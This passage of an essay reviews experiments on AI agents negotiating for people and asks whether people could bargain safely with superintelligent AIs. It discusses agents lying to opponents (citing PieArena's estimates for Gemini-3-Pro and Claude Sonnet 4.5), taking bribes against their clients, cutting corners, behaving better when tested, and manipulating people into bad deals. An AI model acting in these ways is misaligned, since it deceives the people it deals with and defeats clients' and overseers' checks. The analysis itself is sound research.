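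People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Anthropic asked them to rate each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the two sets of purchases and sales without knowing which model was responsible, 17 preferred the Opus set and 11 the Haiku set, a split that could easily be due to chance. The sets contained different things, which made a few dollars' difference in price easy to miss. In everyday life people would see only one set of results, so they would have even less information to judge by.

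Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less. Anthropic acknowledges a study by Alex Imas and two colleagues in which people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents did better in an international competition. In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books, and the company re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. Good instructions therefore probably help, but someone with a weak agent can't expect to make up the difference by telling it to bargain harder.

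### Skill and position

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The two sides had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and got nothing if they failed. Liang and Xu tested a strong, a middling and a weak model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

The three weak models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, even though their instructions told them to refuse such contracts. The mid-level models did so in 0.6 percent, and the strong ones never did. Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering made most of the mistakes. Each model bargained with a copy of itself, so the losses came from bad arithmetic or ignored instructions rather than from a more capable opponent. Such an opponent could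 presumably have caused more losses.

The table below shows how the two sides divided the gains when Liang and Xu paired different models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is weaker than its GPT-5.2, while Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max were the strongest models in the test from Google and Alibaba, respectively.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share of the gains | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 65 percent | 35 percent |
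| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 48 percent | 52 percent |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 39 percent | 61 percent |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 21 percent | 79 percent |

Averaged over both roles, GPT-5.2 got about 59 percent of the gains against its weaker relative. Gemini-3-Pro also got about 59 percent against Qwen3-Max, which was supposed to be its equal. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker is a better guide to who will gain than the model's capability rank. But they paired models from different companies only at the top level, so their results don't show that a good bargaining style could make up for being far less capable.

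Patience mattered more than either. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly a deal lost value for each side. For an impatient side, a deal worth 100 units now might be worth only 40 a round later. In the negotiations between the two OpenAI models, reversing which side was more patient moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, while swapping the models' roles moved it by about 17. Across the main experiment, Liang and Xu could explain less than half of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90 percent of the explained part.

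A party's bargaining position depends on its patience as well as on what it gets if there is no deal. So when two negotiators are close in skill, the one that can wait longer has the advantage. People who needed food or electricity from AIs would be less able to wait, whoever negotiated for them.

The impatient side did better than theory predicts. A very impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13 percent of the gains, but such buyers got about 40 percent when each model bargained with itself. Liang and Xu don't identify the cause. It might be a habit the models learned from human writing about fair deals, and a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily keep it.

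#### Models that ignore their leverage

Some models hardly respond to their position. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People who had done the same task typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000, but two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer all the gain from the sale.

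The researchers then varied how much time pressure each side was under and how good its alternatives were. When the models also had details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000 whether the buyer's position was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 in all six versions of the task. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better. But all four of their models were small, and the larger models in Liang and Xu's experiment did adjust to how patient each side was. Ignoring leverage therefore looks like a weakness of particular models rather than a lasting feature of AI.

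Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a related weakness. Agents told what their opponent valued took this into account early and accurately, but didn't reliably get better deals. Opening offers largely decided the outcome. Relying on this weakness would be unwise, because agents that already understand an opponent's preferences may need only a little more skill to exploit them.

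### People against AI negotiators

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at an elite American business school negotiated with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60.3 percent of the gains and the students got 39.7 percent. The students were always the sellers and GPT-5 the buyer, so part of the gap might come from their roles rather than ability.

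A second task was to negotiate a job offer with several issues, such as salary and location, where both sides can gain by giving way on what matters less to them. The students had just received extra training in this kind of negotiation. Across 40 sessions, they got 53.8 percent of the gains, which isn't a statistically significant lead. Companies have released more capable models since GPT-5 came out in 2025, so the students' result is probably close to the best that people can now expect.

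The same researchers compared pairs of students with pairs of GPT-5 agents in a similar negotiation task about a job. The student pairs achieved 87 percent of the largest possible total gain, and the GPT-5 pairs achieved 96 percent. An AI that could choose its partners might therefore prefer other AIs, even if it could get a larger share from a human.

### What the experiments leave out

Nobody in these experiments could steal, so if an agent in Project Deal refused every offer, its owner still had the snowboard and the $100. Ricardo's law also assumes that each side's disagreement point, meaning what it has if no deal is made, is safe. People among superintelligences might not be able to count on that.

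If people can safely refuse a deal, there is a limit to how much even a highly skilled negotiator can take from them. In the house sale, a superintelligent buyer could push the price down to $225,000, but a seller who understood the offer would refuse anything lower and so would lose only the $10,000 gain. This protection fails if the seller misjudges what the house is worth. In 36 percent of its negotiations with itself, GPT-4o-mini made a deal that lost money for one side, although it could always have refused. A superintelligence might be able to lead people into such mistakes on purpose.

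The two sides also had similar resources. Employees in Project Deal each had $100 and some unwanted belongings, so nobody could buy up the market or hold out for years. Patience mattered a lot in the supply negotiations, so a much richer party, which could wait longer, would probably do better even if it negotiated no better.

The gaps in ability were small too. Opus and Haiku came from the same company and generation, and both could understand every offer the other made. The price difference of about $2.50 between them is weak evidence of how large the difference would be if one side could predict everything the other would do. None of the experiments tested a wide enough range of ability to show whether a weaker party's losses level off or keep rising as the gap widens.

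The agents in Project Deal worked for people, so whatever an Opus agent gained went to an employee. One agent did buy itself 19 ping-pong balls, but only because its owner had told it to buy itself a present. The experiment therefore compared people who had better and worse representatives, and didn't test how people would fare against AIs that wanted the goods for themselves.

### Hiring a strong AI to bargain

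If the quality of the agent decides who does well, people could protect themselves by hiring AIs as capable as the ones they face. Rich people already pay lawyers and brokers to negotiate for them, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could make such help available to almost everyone. Agents could compare contracts, challenge unfair charges and organise many customers to leave a company together. Organising customers would help with a problem in Mohseni's model, where people lose their leverage by undercutting each other.

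Consumer agents already do some of this. Liang and Xu mention one called FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace.

The other side may refuse to deal with a person's AI agent. Many online platforms ban automated visitors, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. According to Pattison and colleagues, an early ruling in that case points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the platform and its user. A superintelligence could likewise insist on negotiating with people directly. People may also dislike dealing with someone else's AI. In the three-player bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players presented as AIs earned about £0.16 less per round than other players when the instructions described them as independent, and about £0.15 less when they were described as acting for a human.

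#### What the agent knows and how hard it tries

An agent also has to know what its client wants. In Project Swap, after chatting with someone for five minutes, an agent was right 61 percent of the time about which of two books that person would prefer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. More capable agents could ask better questions, but they would then hold a great deal of information about their clients that an opponent would want.

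Agents might also cut corners. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes a test of eight models in a simulated shop. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and the researchers had attached a cost to looking at product details. A client who saw only the final purchase wouldn't know that a lower unit price had been available.

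#### Checking the agent's work

Clients who supervise their agents more closely can waste some of the agents' ability. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI that was better at the game than people were. In one version the AI suggested moves, in another it commented on the player's own ideas, and in a third it could play for them. The most popular version was the one with suggestions, which 44 percent of participants preferred, while only 19 percent preferred the one where the AI could play for them. But groups gained significantly more than they did without AI only when it could play for them, because people ignored or changed much of its advice.

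The game gave everyone a reason to cooperate, and players who used the AI as a delegate made the other players better off too, so it is weaker evidence about negotiations in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The same difficulty would still arise with a superintelligent agent. Clients will often make the deal worse by overruling it, but if they never overrule it, they have no protection if it is dishonest.

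Paying the agent by results doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent earns a 10 percent commission, and the opponent wants it to accept a deal worth 10 units less to the client. The agent would lose 1 unit of commission and the opponent would gain 10, so both would profit from any secret payment between 1 and 10 units. A 50 percent commission would only raise the smallest worthwhile bribe to 5 units. The temptation would disappear only if the agent kept everything it won. The client could then charge the agent a fixed price in advance for the right to the deal, but would have to bargain over that price with a superintelligence.

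Clients of human lawyers face a similar problem. Few of them can judge a contract or a legal argument, so they rely on courts, licensing bodies and other lawyers to do it. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish report based on the Financial Times, that Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent should be loyal to its client without trampling on the other side. Professional rules are a reasonable model for today's agents, but perhaps only other superintelligences could judge a superintelligent agent's work, and the opponent could bribe them too.

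People can check agents without being as clever as the agents are. No employee in Project Deal could see that Haiku was getting worse prices, but Anthropic could, because it had assigned the models at random and compared prices for the same items. A consumer body could test agents in the same way and publish the results. This would work well for common purchases, where there are thousands of similar deals to compare, but badly for a single agreement about who controls the world's farmland. It would also fail if agents could tell when they were being tested and behaved better then.

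In *PieArena*, an AI judge estimated that Google's Gemini-3-Pro lied in about 40 percent of cases when negotiating with other models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 32 percent. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly larger shares. Clients might therefore do best with agents that are willing to deceive opponents, but they would have to trust those agents never to deceive them.

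Giving people agents as capable as the AIs they face would make the alignment problem smaller in one respect, because each person would need only their own agent to be loyal, not every AI in the world. Developers also have a commercial reason to make agents loyal, at least in ways customers can notice. But each agent would have to stay loyal while matching the AIs it faced, and bargaining was attractive because it seemed to protect people without anyone solving the alignment problem.

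#### What a good agent can't change

Even a perfectly loyal agent would be limited by its client's bargaining position. In the earlier example where the stronger party could seize the weaker party's property, only 40 of the 100 units were left to bargain over, so the best negotiator couldn't have won the weaker party more than 40. If the stronger party could seize everything and make all 100 units alone, the agent would have nothing to negotiate over.

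An agent could do more if it controlled factories or weapons of its own and could deter seizure. It would then be less like a lawyer and more like the caring AIs that might defend people in a world of rivals. Unlike a client who can switch lawyers after a disagreement, people who depended on an AI for their defence might have no safe way to dismiss it.
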